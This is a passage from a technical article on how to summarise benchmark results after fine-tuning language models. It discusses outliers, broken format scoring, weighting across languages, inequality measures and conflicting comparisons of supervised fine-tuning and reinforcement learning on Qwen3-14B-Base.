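| GPQA-Diamond | +962 | +108 | +105 |
| LiveCodeBench | +1,027 | +120 | +105 |
| HeadQA | +1,002 | +116 | +111 |
| ACPBench | −25 | −1 | +15 |

Without ACPBench, the order of the three models reverses, and only the RL copy shows positive transfer.

The RL copy's TI of 29.3 for non-reasoning tasks is just as fragile. Most of it comes from CoQA, where the score rose from 10.0% to 28.2%. Leaving CoQA out cuts the average relative gain on non-reasoning tasks from 52% to 8%, and the TI from 29.3 to about 5.

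Leave-one-out checks can miss a problem that two benchmarks share. The RL copy's average relative gain in mathematics is 176%, and it stays above 120% when either AIME exam is left out, but it drops to 33% when both are. Benchmarks that closely resemble each other should therefore be left out together.

The base model's 10.7% on ACPBench also looks suspicious. *ACPBench* (Kokel, Katz and colleagues, 2024) contains planning puzzles, such as choosing which of several actions is possible in a given situation. Huan and colleagues used only the multiple-choice questions, which normally have four options, so guessing should get about 25%. Even on a test of only 100 questions, a guesser would score 10.7% or less under one time in a thousand.

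The base model's score is therefore probably due to the marking program failing to read most of its answers, rather than to a lack of ability. Qwen2.5-7B-Base, an older model half the size, scored 26.8% in the same study. The scores after training also fit this explanation. The three copies finished between 65.4% and 69.3% despite very different training, and Alibaba's own post-trained Qwen3-14B scored 64.3% when answering directly. Perhaps all of them could already do most of these puzzles and only had to learn how to present an answer. Reading a few dozen of the base model's outputs would confirm or rule out the marking problem.

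The size of the index (TI) depends almost entirely on what the base model would have scored if its answers had been readable. The TI would be about +227 if the base model had done no better than guessing, and about −8 if it had scored 64.3%, like the post-trained model.

Other base models in the study have the same problem. Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.3% on ACPBench and 2.4% on GPQA-Diamond, another four-option test. Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 8.2% and 2.5% on the same two tests. A sensible rule, set before anyone sees the fine-tuned results, is to leave a benchmark out of the average until the base model scores at least as well as guessing.

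Format failures can pull an average down as well. *Don't Claim Benchmark-Oriented Optimization Improves General Coding Capability* (2026) compared seven base models with versions fine-tuned to work as coding agents. Across 7,539 results on three other coding benchmarks, the share of right answers fell from 52.4% to 43.1%. The most common change was from a right answer to one that the test software couldn't run, often because the model had wrapped its code in tags. But more than half of the losses came from conceptual errors, so fixing the format would not have removed the whole decline.

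### Small typical changes and large losses

Dymkiewicz and colleagues ran a much larger study, in which the mean and the median give very different impressions. They fine-tuned seven instruction-tuned models, three from the Llama 3 family (1B, 3B and 8B) and four from Qwen2.5 (0.5B to 7B). Each run used LoRA for three passes through the training questions of one benchmark in one language, such as science questions in French.

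The tests came from eight benchmarks covering common sense, knowledge, factuality, mathematics, coding and social bias. The number of languages per benchmark ranges from 4 for social bias to 32 for three of the others, giving 149 combinations of benchmark and language. A test counts as a win if the score rose at all and as harm if it fell by more than one point.

| What differs from the training data | Mean change (points) | Median change (points) | Win rate | Harm rate |
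|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language only | +1.63 | +0.79 | 67% | 11% |
| Task only | −1.57 | −0.04 | 39% | 31% |
| Task and language | −1.23 | −0.09 | 35% | 28% |

When only the task differs, the median is −0.04, so about half the scores stayed level or improved. The mean is much lower, at −1.57, so some of the losses must have been large. From the table, we can calculate that the harmed tests lost at least 4.4 points on average. This minimum assumes that the wins added nothing to the mean, and that every loss too small to count as harm was as large as the median and the one-point threshold allow. Since the wins did add something, the real figure is higher.

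Many of the large losses were in mathematics. Dymkiewicz and colleagues also report how much training on each of the six kinds of task changed scores on each of the other five, on average. Of these 30 effects, half are gains and half are losses, with a median of −0.07 points and a mean of −1.77. The largest gain is 2.0 points, while training on factuality lowered mathematics scores by 15.8. Leaving out the five effects on mathematics raises the mean to −0.58. A developer should therefore expect much less damage than the overall mean suggests if they don't need mathematics, and much more if they do.

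The study doesn't show why mathematics scores fell so much. The models may have lost some ability, or they may have learned to give short answers without writing out the steps.

The mean change across all results is −0.75 points, but this depends heavily on the mix of tests. According to the language lists, about 81% of the pairings of training data and test differ in both task and language, 16% in language only and 2% in task only. Weighting the three groups equally would give a mean of about −0.4 points.

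The same weighting affects the most encouraging result, the gain of 1.63 points when only the language differs. Dymkiewicz and colleagues call this kind of transfer "reliably positive". It varies a great deal by task, though:

| Kind of task | Mean change in other languages (points) | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Social bias | +10.50 | 87% |
| Factuality | +4.16 | 86% |
| Common sense | +0.98 | 72% |
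| Knowledge | +0.75 | 63% |
| Coding | −0.06 | 7% |
| Mathematics | −3.21 | 37% |

Training on mathematics in one language lowered mathematics scores in the others. TruthfulQA, the only factuality benchmark, is weighted heavily because it is one of the three benchmarks that cover 32 languages, and it accounts for roughly 70% of the average gain. Without it, the average gain would be about 0.6 points.

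Unequal coverage also distorts comparisons between groups. Dymkiewicz and colleagues describe Turkish as the clearest "hub" language, because training in Turkish raised scores on the same benchmark in other languages by 7.1 points, and training in other languages raised Turkish scores by 9.6. But the bias test is the only benchmark with a Turkish version, and it had by far the largest gains. Japanese, Korean, Swahili, Thai and Yoruba, which they describe as poor at both giving and receiving transfer, are all missing from the three largest benchmarks, including TruthfulQA. The ranking may therefore say as much about the benchmarks as about the languages. ("Averaging over languages" looks at further problems of this kind.)

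An average over seven models also poorly predicts the result for any one of them. After training on factuality, the 7B Qwen model lost an average of 1.1 points on other tasks, while the 3B Llama model lost 4.5. Given any two tests, a pair of models agreed on which test had the better result only about 60–63% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

### Alternatives to the mean

Several other summaries are available for the four "other reasoning" benchmarks of Huan and colleagues:

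| Summary | SFT without thinking | SFT with thinking | RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of the relative gains | +134% | +135% | +148% |
| Relative gain of the mean scores | +46% | +50% | +69% |
| Mean change (points) | +14.0 | +15.2 | +20.8 |
| Median change (points) | +1.8 | +5.3 | +13.0 |
| Mean change without ACPBench (points) | −0.9 | +0.9 | +9.5 |
| Benchmarks that fell by more than one point | 2 of 4 | 2 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
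| Worst change (points) | −6.2 | −7.8 | +2.6 |

The RL copy comes out ahead in every row, but its lead looks slight in the first row and substantial in most of the others. (Huan and colleagues print a mean score of 60.0 for it on these benchmarks. The four scores average 51.0, so its lead over SFT with thinking is about 6 points rather than 15.)

Medians and trimmed means, which drop a fixed share of the highest and lowest values before averaging, limit the effect of extreme results. That helps with ACPBench, where the extreme result is probably an artefact. In the study by Dymkiewicz and colleagues, the extreme results include large losses in mathematics, which the median of −0.04 does not reflect. Evaluators need to investigate an outlier before deciding whether to reduce its influence. With only four benchmarks, trimming one from each end leaves two, and their average is the median.

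Harm rates are useful in practice because they show how often fine-tuning made performance noticeably worse. However, they count a fall of 1.1 points the same as a fall of 15.8, and some falls of just over one point are noise. Dymkiewicz and colleagues acknowledge that another threshold could change their rates. Reporting the harm rate at thresholds of one, three and five points would show what share of the falls are small.

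Win rates should be reported with the number of ties. For coding, only 7% of the scores in other languages rose, which a reader could easily mistake for widespread harm. But the mean change was just −0.06 points, and one problem on a 164-problem coding test is worth 0.6 points, so most of the remaining scores probably didn't change at all.

The worst change matters most when a decline in any part of the model's performance is unacceptable, but it grows with the number of tests. If fine-tuning has no effect and each measured change has a standard error of 1.4 points, the worst of 20 independent tests will show a fall of about 2.6 points on average, and the worst of 100 a fall of about 3.5.

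A histogram or a full table avoids having to choose one summary. *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning* (2026) plots the change in misalignment score for 121 fine-tuned versions of Qwen3-14B and 92 of Gemma3-12B-it, separately for each risk category. In many categories the standard deviation is larger than the mean, so a model's score can easily move in the opposite direction from the average. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) reports the change in each behaviour alongside the unweighted mean of those changes. The individual changes are needed because the benchmark drops behaviours that have too few usable test items for a given training set, so two means may cover different behaviours.

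Some evaluators avoid the problem of scale by using only the order of the models on each benchmark. Mean win rate, for example, is the share of competing models that a model beats on a benchmark, averaged over the benchmarks. In *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?*, Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues (2026) calculated how many of the 57 subjects in MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, a developer would have to train on to put a model at the top of a table of 22. They assumed that training on a subject raises the model's score on it to 100% and does not lower its other scores. A typical model would need training on 16 subjects if the table ranks by the mean, 23 by the median and 44.5 by mean win rate. They were studying cheating, but the figures also suggest that a few unusual results are less likely to decide a ranking by mean win rate.

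A drawback of mean win rates is that a model's position depends on which others are in the table. Suppose that recipe A transfers better than recipe B on three benchmarks out of five, so their mean win rates are 60% and 40%. Adding recipe C, which comes last on those three benchmarks and between B and A on the other two, leaves A at 60% but lifts B to 70% and into first place, although neither A's nor B's results have changed. Comparing each pair by the number of benchmarks won avoids this, but it can produce a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. *Beyond Arrow* (2026) reviews work that applies voting theory to such choices, including a 2024 finding that there is a trade-off between the diversity of a set of benchmarks and the stability of its rankings.

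HELM, a large evaluation project, first used mean win rate because its tests had different kinds of scores. In 2025 one of its leaderboards used mean scores instead, partly because win rates depended on which models were compared and could change with tiny differences in score. When the comparison is only between a fine-tuned model and its base, the fine-tuned model's mean win rate is just the share of benchmarks on which the score rose.

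## Averaging over languages

A model's average over several languages can rise while it gets much worse in some of them. OpenThinker2-7B, made by SFT from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, is a clear case. When Yang and colleagues tested it on MATH500 in eleven languages, its average was 55.6%, up from 50.9% for its base model. The scores in each language look less reassuring:

| Language | Base (%) | OpenThinker2-7B (%) | Change (points) |
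|---|---|---|---|
| Japanese | 52.4 | 70.0 | +17.6 |
| Chinese | 53.0 | 65.8 | +12.8 |
| English | 74.8 | 86.0 | +11.2 |
| French | 62.6 | 73.0 | +10.4 |
| Thai | 49.8 | 58.8 | +9.0 |
| German | 56.6 | 63.0 | +6.4 |
| Spanish | 69.0 | 74.8 | +5.8 |
| Russian | 59.6 | 64.8 | +5.2 |
| Bengali | 37.6 | 34.4 | −3.2 |
| Swahili | 18.0 | 12.6 | −5.4 |
| Telugu | 26.6 | 8.4 | −18.2 |

In Telugu, correct answers fell from 133 out of 500 to 42. The fall in Bengali could be due to chance, but the falls in Swahili and Telugu are both more than three standard errors by the rule of thumb given earlier.

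The three languages whose scores fell are also the three in which the base model was weakest. An average can easily hide their losses, because a language can't lose more points than it had. Their scores before fine-tuning added up to 82.2 points, and the other eight languages gained a total of 78.4. If OpenThinker2-7B had failed every problem in Bengali, Swahili and Telugu, its eleven-language average would have been only 0.3 points below the base model's.

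An average that barely changes can also hide losses. The SFT run on 1,000 English problems, described in the first section, lowered the average of the ten other languages by 0.3 points, which is too little to interpret. But Yang and colleagues report that the average over Bengali, Swahili and Telugu fell from 27.4% to 22.1%, so the other seven languages must have gained about 1.8 points on average. The 5.3-point fall is roughly four standard errors, even after allowing for all three languages using the same problems. It comes from one training run, though, and another run might give a different result.

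### Why losses gather in low-resource languages

Yang and colleagues classify Bengali, Swahili and Telugu as low-resource languages, which means that models see relatively little text in them during training. *DEPART* (Uppadhyay, Kodali and colleagues, 2026) tested seven open models in 63 languages and sorted the languages into five tiers by available resources. The average score rose from 42% in the lowest tier to 70% in the highest. The best predictor of a language's score was how closely the model's internal states for that language resembled its states for English. An increase of one standard deviation in this similarity was associated with scores 6.5 points higher on tests of understanding and 9.4 points higher on tests of reasoning.

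These are scores of finished models, so they don't show what fine-tuning does. They do suggest why English training might help Telugu less than it helps French. If the model processes Telugu differently from English, less of what it learns in English will apply. Gains in another run by Yang and colleagues fit this explanation. After RL on English problems, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct gained 6.0 points on MATH500 in the three low-resource languages and 16.5 points in the seven others.

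The losses need a different explanation from the smaller gains. One possible cause is that all languages share the same weights, and training on English data doesn't penalise the model for getting worse at Telugu. Another is the token limit. Tokenizers often split words in low-resource languages into many more tokens than English words. Yang and colleagues capped responses from the smaller models at about 8,900 tokens, so a model that has learned to write long solutions might run out of tokens in Telugu on a problem that it could finish in English. Counting unfinished answers in each language would show how much this matters.

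Writing systems may also matter. Bandarkar, Ansell and Cohn (2026), in *Large Reasoning Models Struggle to Transfer Parametric Knowledge Across Scripts*, asked five reasoning models about local facts from around the world. The chance of a right answer was 12–13 points higher when the question was in the same script as the fact's original language. Sharing a language family made no significant difference once they had accounted for script and for reading ability in the language. But script alone can't explain the OpenThinker2-7B results, because performance fell in Swahili, which uses the Latin alphabet, and rose in Japanese, Chinese and Thai, which don't.

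Resource level doesn't explain everything either. Dymkiewicz and colleagues found that Japanese, Thai and Swahili usually lost whichever language they trained on, while Gujarati usually gained, and Japanese has far more text than Gujarati. (Their languages had different sets of benchmarks, as the previous section explained, so this may partly reflect the tests.)

Fine-tuning can improve a model more in its weaker languages. Bandarkar and colleagues trained two models on a few hundred examples in various languages showing how to work out which name a transliterated word stands for. The improvement was modest, but larger in low-resource languages and on questions that crossed scripts.

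### The choice of languages decides the average

OpenThinker2-7B lost 8.9 points on average in the three low-resource languages and gained 9.8 in the other eight. If low-resource languages made up more than about 52% of the list instead of 27%, with the same average changes in each group, the overall average change would be negative. A developer who tested only English, Spanish, French, German, Chinese and Japanese would report a gain of 10.7 points.

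*MultiLoKo* (2025), a test of local knowledge in 31 languages, expresses this uncertainty by giving each average with a margin of two standard errors calculated across languages. For OpenThinker2-7B, the changes in the eleven languages have a standard deviation of 10.1 points, so the average gain is 4.7 points with a margin of 6.1, calculated the same way. The margin is only a rough guide because test languages are not picked at random, but the interval includes zero, which is a good reason not to conclude from these eleven languages that the model has become better at mathematics in a typical language.

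Adding languages helps, if suitable questions exist. Romanou, Grandury and colleagues (2026) assembled more than 220,000 questions for *INCLUDE-2.0*, mostly from local exams, in 91 languages, 32 of them African. The largest earlier benchmark in their comparison covers 44 languages. Every question has an English translation, and Llama 3.1 8B scored 34.7% on the originals and 47.0% on the translations. If a fine-tuned model's score fell only on the originals, that would suggest the model had become worse at the language, while a fall on both would point to lost knowledge or some other general problem.

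Comparing scores directly between languages is risky because the questions differ. Models scored about 14 points lower on regional facts recorded mainly in local sources than on widely documented ones. A language whose exams contain many facts from local sources will look weak for that reason alone. Comparing a fine-tuned model with its base on the same questions avoids this problem.

Uneven coverage also distorts averages over several benchmarks. *Quantifying Language Disparities in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2025) found that ranking languages by their average score misplaced several low-resource languages, because different benchmarks covered different languages. *On the Robustness of Multilingual Text Embedding Rankings Across Learning Tasks, Languages* (2026) warns that simple averaging can bias model rankings towards the languages with the most tests.

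### The Parallel Scaling Law and its shrinking set of languages

The set of languages can also change during a comparison. Yang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with RL on 1,000 problems in English, then repeated the run with the same problems also in Russian, then in Russian and French, and so on up to seven added languages. MTI, the ratio of relative gains in untrained and training languages, rose from 2.50 with one added language to 3.63 with seven. They fitted the curve $2.00X^{0.29}$, where $X$ is the number of training languages, and called the pattern the Parallel Scaling Law. They took the rise in MTI as a sign that the model's reasoning was becoming less dependent on language.

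Every language added to the training data leaves the untrained set. MTI covers nine untrained languages after one language is added, but only Swahili, Japanese and Telugu after seven. French, Spanish and German leave the set early, and their relative gains tend to be small because the base model already did well in them. Swahili and Telugu stay to the end, and a few extra points in either make a large relative gain.

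The effect is visible in a single model. These are the relative gains, in per cent, of the one trained on English and Russian, with Swahili, Japanese and Telugu on top and the two training languages below:

$$\frac{(45.56+18.32+27.07)/3}{(4.81+10.74)/2}=\frac{30.32}{7.78}=3.90$$

Its published MTI over nine languages is 2.50. Leaving out six of those languages raises it to 3.90, which is higher than the 3.63 of the model trained on eight languages. The table makes the same calculation for every run:

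| Languages added to English | Untrained languages | Published MTI | MTI on Swahili, Japanese and Telugu | Average accuracy on those three (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 1.16 | 1.28 | 35.1 |
| Russian | 9 | 2.50 | 3.90 | 40.7 |
| + French | 8 | 2.65 | 3.54 | 40.1 |
| + Spanish | 7 | 3.00 | 3.40 | 39.7 |
| + German | 6 | 3.28 | 4.01 | 41.3 |
| + Bengali | 5 | 3.48 | 4.47 | 44.4 |
| + Thai | 4 | 3.53 | 4.19 | 45.5 |
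| + Chinese | 3 | 3.63 | 3.63 | 45.1 |

On a fixed set of test languages, MTI jumps when the first language is added and then shows no clear trend.

(The calculations use accuracies from a later version of the paper, which reproduce all the published MTIs to within 0.01. The first version swapped the Swahili and Chinese scores in most rows, and a few of its relative gains didn't match its accuracies. Using those relative gains gives about 4.2 instead of 4.0 with German added, and 3.9 instead of 4.5 with Bengali. There is no clear trend either way. The later version also drops the word "law" and describes the curve as a descriptive summary.)

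The extra languages did have an effect. Average accuracy on the three languages rose from 40.7% with one added language to 45.1% with seven, a gain of about three standard errors. The ratio does not show this because its denominator, the average relative gain on the training languages, also rose, from 7.8% to 14.0%. This happened because Bengali, Thai and Chinese, which had larger relative gains than most of the European languages, joined the training set.

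Using the same languages in the denominator each time doesn't make the ratio reliable. With only English in the denominator, the ratio rises from 6.3 with one added language to 21.1 with seven, largely because the gain in English shrinks from 3.6 points to 1.8. The same runs can therefore show a steady rise, no trend or a steep rise, depending on which languages are in the numerator and denominator. Accuracy on languages that never appear in training is much easier to interpret.

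The accuracies also don't seem to follow a smooth law. Adding French, Spanish and German barely raised accuracy on the three untrained languages. The largest gain after Russian came with Bengali, from 41.3% to 44.4%. This might be chance, since each setting was run only once, or Bengali might help Swahili and Telugu more than another European language does.

The gain from adding a second training language to English is better supported, since accuracy on the three untrained languages rose from 35.1% to 40.7%. Part of this gain probably comes from doubling the data. Yang and colleagues checked this by training on 2,000 different English problems, which raised the eleven-language average from 54.2% to 55.8%. Training on 1,000 English problems and their Russian translations raised it to 57.9%. More data therefore accounts for somewhat less than half of the improvement in that average, and the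 second language seems to account for the rest.

### Which languages count for how much

A plain average gives every language the same weight, although Thai has far fewer speakers than English. Blasi and colleagues (2021), in *Systematic Inequalities in Language Technology Performance across the World's Languages*, proposed weighting each language by the demand for it. They divide a system's performance in a language by the best possible performance to get its utility there, and then average the utilities with weights that depend on the number of speakers. For accuracy, the best possible performance is 100%, so the effect of fine-tuning on their measure is a weighted average of the point changes:

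$$\Delta M_\tau=\sum_l\frac{n_l^{\tau}}{\sum_j n_j^{\tau}}\,(t_l-b_l)$$

Here $n_l$ is the number of speakers of language $l$, and $b_l$ and $t_l$ are the scores before and after fine-tuning. Every speaker counts equally when $\tau=1$, and every language counts equally when $\tau=0$. *GlobalBench* (2023), which tracks progress across many languages and tasks, reports both versions.

Suppose a model gains 2 points in a language with 900 million speakers and loses 3 points in each of two languages with 50 million. Weighted by speakers, the average change is 0.9 × 2 − 0.1 × 3 = +1.5 points. With equal weights, the average change is (2 − 3 − 3)/3 = −1.3 points. If each weight is proportional to the number of speakers raised to the power $\tau$, the sign changes at $\tau\approx0.38$, and nobody would have a strong reason to prefer that value to 0.3 or 0.5.

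The OpenThinker models' results also depend heavily on how the languages are weighted. The first row below weights each language by its rough number of speakers worldwide, from about 1.5 billion for English to 60 million for Thai. In the last row, the three low-resource languages together count as much as the other eight.

| Weighting | OpenThinker2-7B (points) | OpenThinker3-7B (points) |
|---|---|---|
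| By number of speakers | about +9 | about +10 |
| Equal per language | +4.7 | +5.1 |
| Equal per language family | +3.6 | +3.2 |
| Equal per resource group | +0.4 | −0.4 |

Weighting each language by its number of speakers makes sense for a company with customers everywhere, but it counts bilingual people more than once and doesn't reflect who uses the model. Someone with an existing product can do better by weighting each language by its share of requests.

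Weighting languages equally makes sense for measuring how many languages a model serves. But the world has about 6,500 languages, so an equal average over eleven covers less than 0.2% of them.

Weighting by family stops a group of related languages from dominating the average, which matters here because six of the eleven languages are Indo-European. Bandarkar and colleagues' findings suggest that script may be a more useful grouping than family, at least for factual knowledge.

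Giving resource groups equal weight makes losses in low-resource languages easy to see, but the result then depends on how the evaluator groups the languages. Yang and colleagues, for example, count Bengali as low-resource but not Thai. It is best to take the groups from an existing classification and choose the weights before seeing any scores.

### Measuring inequality between languages

Another approach is to measure how unequal the scores are. *Evaluating the Diversity, Equity and Inclusion of NLP Technology* (2022) uses the Gini coefficient, which economists use for incomes. It is the average difference between all pairs of scores, divided by twice the mean. For scores $y_1,\dots,y_n$ with mean $\bar y$,

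$$G=\frac{1}{2n^2\bar y}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}|y_i-y_j|$$

A value of 0 means that all languages have the same score, and values near 1 mean that almost all the right answers are in one language. Sen welfare, named after the economist Amartya Sen, combines this with the average as $\bar y(1-G)$. These are the results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and three models trained from it, based on their MATH500 scores in the eleven languages:

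| Model | Mean (%) | Gini | Sen welfare | Lowest score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 50.9 | 0.18 | 41.8 | 18.0 |
| RL on 1,000 English problems | 54.2 | 0.17 | 44.8 | 19.4 |
| OpenThinker2-7B | 55.6 | 0.23 | 42.7 | 8.4 |
| OpenThinker3-7B | 56.0 | 0.26 | 41.7 | 10.4 |

OpenThinker3-7B has the highest mean but the lowest Sen welfare, slightly below that of the untuned model. OpenThinker2-7B has higher Sen welfare than its base, even though it loses more than two-thirds of its right answers in Telugu.

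The Gini coefficient has a serious weakness when used alone because, as Uppadhyay and colleagues point out, it doesn't depend on how good the scores are. If fine-tuning halved the score in every language, the coefficient would stay the same. It can also be small when the gaps between languages are substantial. Even the model with the lowest coefficient in their study had an average gap between its best and worst languages of about a third of its mean score.

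Inequality can also fall because the strongest language got worse. In the runs with added languages, the gap between English and the average of the other languages narrowed from 27.5 points with English-only training to 18.8 with seven languages added. Of that 8.7-point reduction, 2.6 points came from a lower English score. Reporting both the English score and the average of the others shows this drop, which would look like progress if only the gap or the Gini coefficient were reported.

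The lowest score across languages is easier to understand, and some researchers recommend choosing the model whose lowest score is highest. But this rule ignores every language except each model's worst. It ranks OpenThinker3-7B above OpenThinker2-7B, although OpenThinker3-7B's Bengali score fell by 20.6 points and OpenThinker2-7B's by only 3.2.

### Reporting results by language

The most useful report is a full table of scores before and after fine-tuning, for the same languages in every run. If the study adds training languages along the way, it helps to set some aside at the start and never train on them. A shorter summary can then give the changes by group:

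| Model | English (points) | Seven other languages (points) | Bengali, Swahili and Telugu (points) | Worst change (points) | Off-target rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RL on 1,000 English problems | +4.4 | +3.7 | +2.1 | Chinese, +0.4 | 0.5 |
| s1.1-7B | +1.0 | +3.0 | −2.8 | Telugu, −6.2 | 12.8 |
| OpenThinker2-7B | +11.2 | +9.6 | −8.9 | Telugu, −18.2 | 36.1 |
| OpenThinker3-7B | +11.0 | +11.8 | −12.5 | Bengali, −20.6 | 60.8 |

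Noise exaggerates the worst change across languages, as it does across benchmarks. Bandarkar and colleagues also found that answers to individual questions varied more between runs in low-resource languages, so those languages are good candidates for repeated runs.

Checking the worst language can also expose broken tests. On GPQA-Diamond, OpenThinker2-32B scored 58.6% in French but 0.0% in both Japanese and Telugu. Random guessing would score far higher than zero, so the marking or the output format almost certainly failed in those two languages. The published average of 42.9% includes both zeros, and without them it would be about 52.5%.

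Evaluators should report the off-target rate alongside accuracy because two models with similar accuracy can differ greatly in how often they reply in the right language. Yang and colleagues compared the RL model trained only on English with the one trained on English and Russian, without the instruction to answer in the language of the question. The models' accuracies were almost equal, at 57.8% and 58.4%, but the English-only model had an off-target rate of 75.8%, compared with 0.4% for the other. At most 24.2% of the English-only model's responses could therefore have been correct and in the right language, compared with at least 58.0% of the other's. Evaluators who have the individual responses can count exactly how many meet both conditions for each language.

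## Comparing training methods by how well they transfer

To compare two training methods, evaluators fine-tune two copies of the same base model, one with each method, and measure how each copy's held-out scores change. The runs should differ only in the method, which is hard to arrange when the methods need different data and settings. The best-known dispute of this kind is over whether RL transfers better than SFT.

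In *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) trained models on arithmetic and navigation tasks, then changed the rules or the images. Models trained by RL performed well after the changes, while SFT models tended to have memorised their training data. SFT was still useful as a first stage because it made the output format stable enough for RL to work.

Huan and colleagues compared RL and SFT on ordinary benchmarks. As described earlier, RL transferred better both in the public models they tested and in their controlled runs on Qwen3-14B-Base. The controlled runs are the better evidence. Their SFT copies learned from Qwen3-32B's solutions, with wrong ones removed. On LiveCodeBench, the base model scored 29.7%, the RL copy 40.6% and the two SFT copies 21.9% and 23.5%.

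### Three runs of nearly the same experiment

Two teams have since repeated this comparison on Qwen3-14B-Base, again with SFT on solutions from Qwen3-32B. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) reused the data of Huan and colleagues. In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) used 20,480 problems from another collection and trained for much longer. Each cell below gives the base score, then the scores after SFT and after RL, in per cent. The SFT scores are for models trained on solutions with long reasoning.

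| Test | Huan and colleagues | Cheng and colleagues | Ren and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 (trained task) | 60.4 → 85.0 / 87.8 | 75.5 → 87.7 / 87.4 | 77.8 → 95.1 / 86.6 |
| AIME 2024 (trained task) | 13.0 → 52.0 / 55.7 | 14.3 → 63.0 / 33.1 | 14.7 → 66.0 / 19.7 |
| LiveCodeBench | 29.7 → 21.9 / 40.6 | 29.4 → 18.8 / 35.3 | 37.5 → 55.1 / 44.0 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 42.6 → 55.9 / 57.7 | 42.4 → 56.1 / 47.3 | 41.8 → 63.3 / 51.2 |
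| IFEval | 69.2 → 42.3 / 70.0 | 66.2 → 22.0 / 59.6 | 64.2 → 68.9 / 65.9 |
| HaluEval | 35.7 → 2.3 / 40.7 | 35.8 → 0.0 / 29.1 | 54.7 → 72.8 / 67.5 |

(Ren and colleagues also give 44.1% as the base score on GPQA-Diamond.)

The RL results are fairly similar across the four held-out tests, ranging from a loss of 7 points to a gain of 15, while the SFT results range from a loss of 44 points to a gain of 22. Most of the disagreement is therefore about SFT, which did badly outside mathematics in two studies and better than RL in the third.

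RL also caused losses. In Cheng and colleagues' run, Qwen3-14B lost 6.6 points on IFEval and 8.2 on a test of tool use. When they gave the same mathematics training to Gemma-3-12B-IT, an instruction-tuned model from Google, several scores moved in the opposite direction from Qwen's. Gemma gained 9.3 points on tool use but lost 4.3 on ACPBench, where Qwen had gained 11.8. A result from one base model is therefore weak evidence about a method in general.

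How well RL transfers also depends on the subject being tested. *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Tan, Geng and colleagues, 2025) reports only marginal gains in coding and science after RL on mathematics, and the larger models got worse at logic puzzles. In *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025), RL on other subjects improved performance in mathematics, coding and science, while logic, simulation and questions about tables improved mainly when the training included them.

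### Lost ability or unreadable answers

As explained earlier, a HaluEval score near zero can't come from ignorance alone. Cheng and colleagues' scoring methods help explain it. On most tests the model had to write an answer, but on HEAD-QA and MC-TACO they compared the probabilities it gave to the options, so the format of its writing couldn't affect those scores.

| Test scored by probabilities | Qwen: base → SFT / RL (%) | Gemma: base → SFT / RL (%) |
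|---|---|---|
| HEAD-QA | 36.1 → 36.4 / 37.0 | 39.2 → 34.3 / 38.7 |
| MC-TACO | 50.0 → 66.7 / 63.5 | 76.5 → 67.4 / 68.1 |

Qwen did about as well after SFT as after RL on these two tests, which suggests that much of SFT's deficit elsewhere came from how the model wrote its answers. Gemma lost some ability after SFT, but on MC-TACO it lost almost as much after RL.

Token limits may explain some of the worst scores. The SFT solutions could be up to 16,384 tokens long, but the limit on the tool-use test and on a science test was 4,096. Both SFT models scored 0.0% on the science test, down from 42.2% and 36.7%. A model that has learned to reason at length may have reached the limit before giving an answer. But the limit on HaluEval was 32,768 tokens, so truncation is unlikely to explain the zeros there.

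This weakens the claim that SFT erased general abilities that RL preserved, though the SFT losses still matter to anyone who uses the model with those prompts and limits.

### Training for longer and on better answers

Ren and colleagues offer another explanation, that earlier SFT runs stopped too soon. When they trained for one pass through the data, as they say Huan and colleagues did, mathematics scores improved a lot while other scores improved little or got worse. They then trained for eight passes, or 640 steps. The LiveCodeBench score fell from 37.5% to 14.8% within 20 steps, returned to its starting level by step 40 and finished at 55.1%. The average response grew from under 800 tokens to about 22,000 at step 40, then shrank to 12,500. The IFEval score fell from 64.2% to 36.1% before finishing at 68.9%.

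Testing the model at step 20 would suggest that SFT destroys coding ability, while testing it at step 640 would suggest that SFT transfers very well. But stopping early doesn't explain the results of Cheng and colleagues. Their SFT run lasted 117 steps, with twice as many examples per step and the same peak learning rate. In both steps and examples, it had passed the point at which Ren and colleagues' model recovered, yet their model scored 18.8% on LiveCodeBench. The problems, the learning-rate schedule or the evaluation must account for the rest of the difference.

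Longer training can also do harm. *RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT* (2025) reports nearly the opposite pattern in Llama-3.2-11B and Qwen2.5-7B, whose out-of-distribution scores peaked early in SFT and then declined. Ren and colleagues also saw broad losses when they trained for 16 passes at double the learning rate and held that rate constant. No single number of steps is fair to SFT in every setting, so comparisons need several checkpoints.

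The solutions matter at least as much as the schedule. Ren and colleagues ran SFT on the same questions with three kinds of solution:

| Solutions used for SFT | MATH500 (%) | LiveCodeBench (%) | IFEval (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 77.8 | 37.5 | 64.2 |
| Qwen3-32B's reasoning and final write-up | 95.1 | 55.1 | 68.9 |
| Qwen3-32B's final write-up only | 82.4 | 40.3 | 71.7 |
| Short human solutions of mixed quality | 74.8 | 20.4 | 52.8 |

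The last two rows differ by about 20 points on LiveCodeBench, although the method and questions are the same. A study that used only the human solutions would find that SFT transfers badly, and RL, which needs no written solutions, would look better by comparison.

The base model has to be strong enough to learn from long solutions. With the same data and schedule, Qwen3-1.7B-Base fell from 58.9% to 56.2% on MATH500 and from 9.1% to 7.0% on LiveCodeBench. Its LiveCodeBench responses still averaged about 29,000 tokens at the end of training, close to the limit of 32,768, so many were probably unfinished.

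Ren and colleagues don't claim that SFT is better in general. They matched SFT and RL on questions, batch size and number of updates, but not on total compute, and RL results depend on how the reward is designed. For example, giving credit for good formatting even when the answer was wrong raised the RL model's IFEval score from 65.9% to 69.7%. The RL model also improved little on harder mathematics, gaining 5 points on AIME 2024 while the SFT model gained 51.

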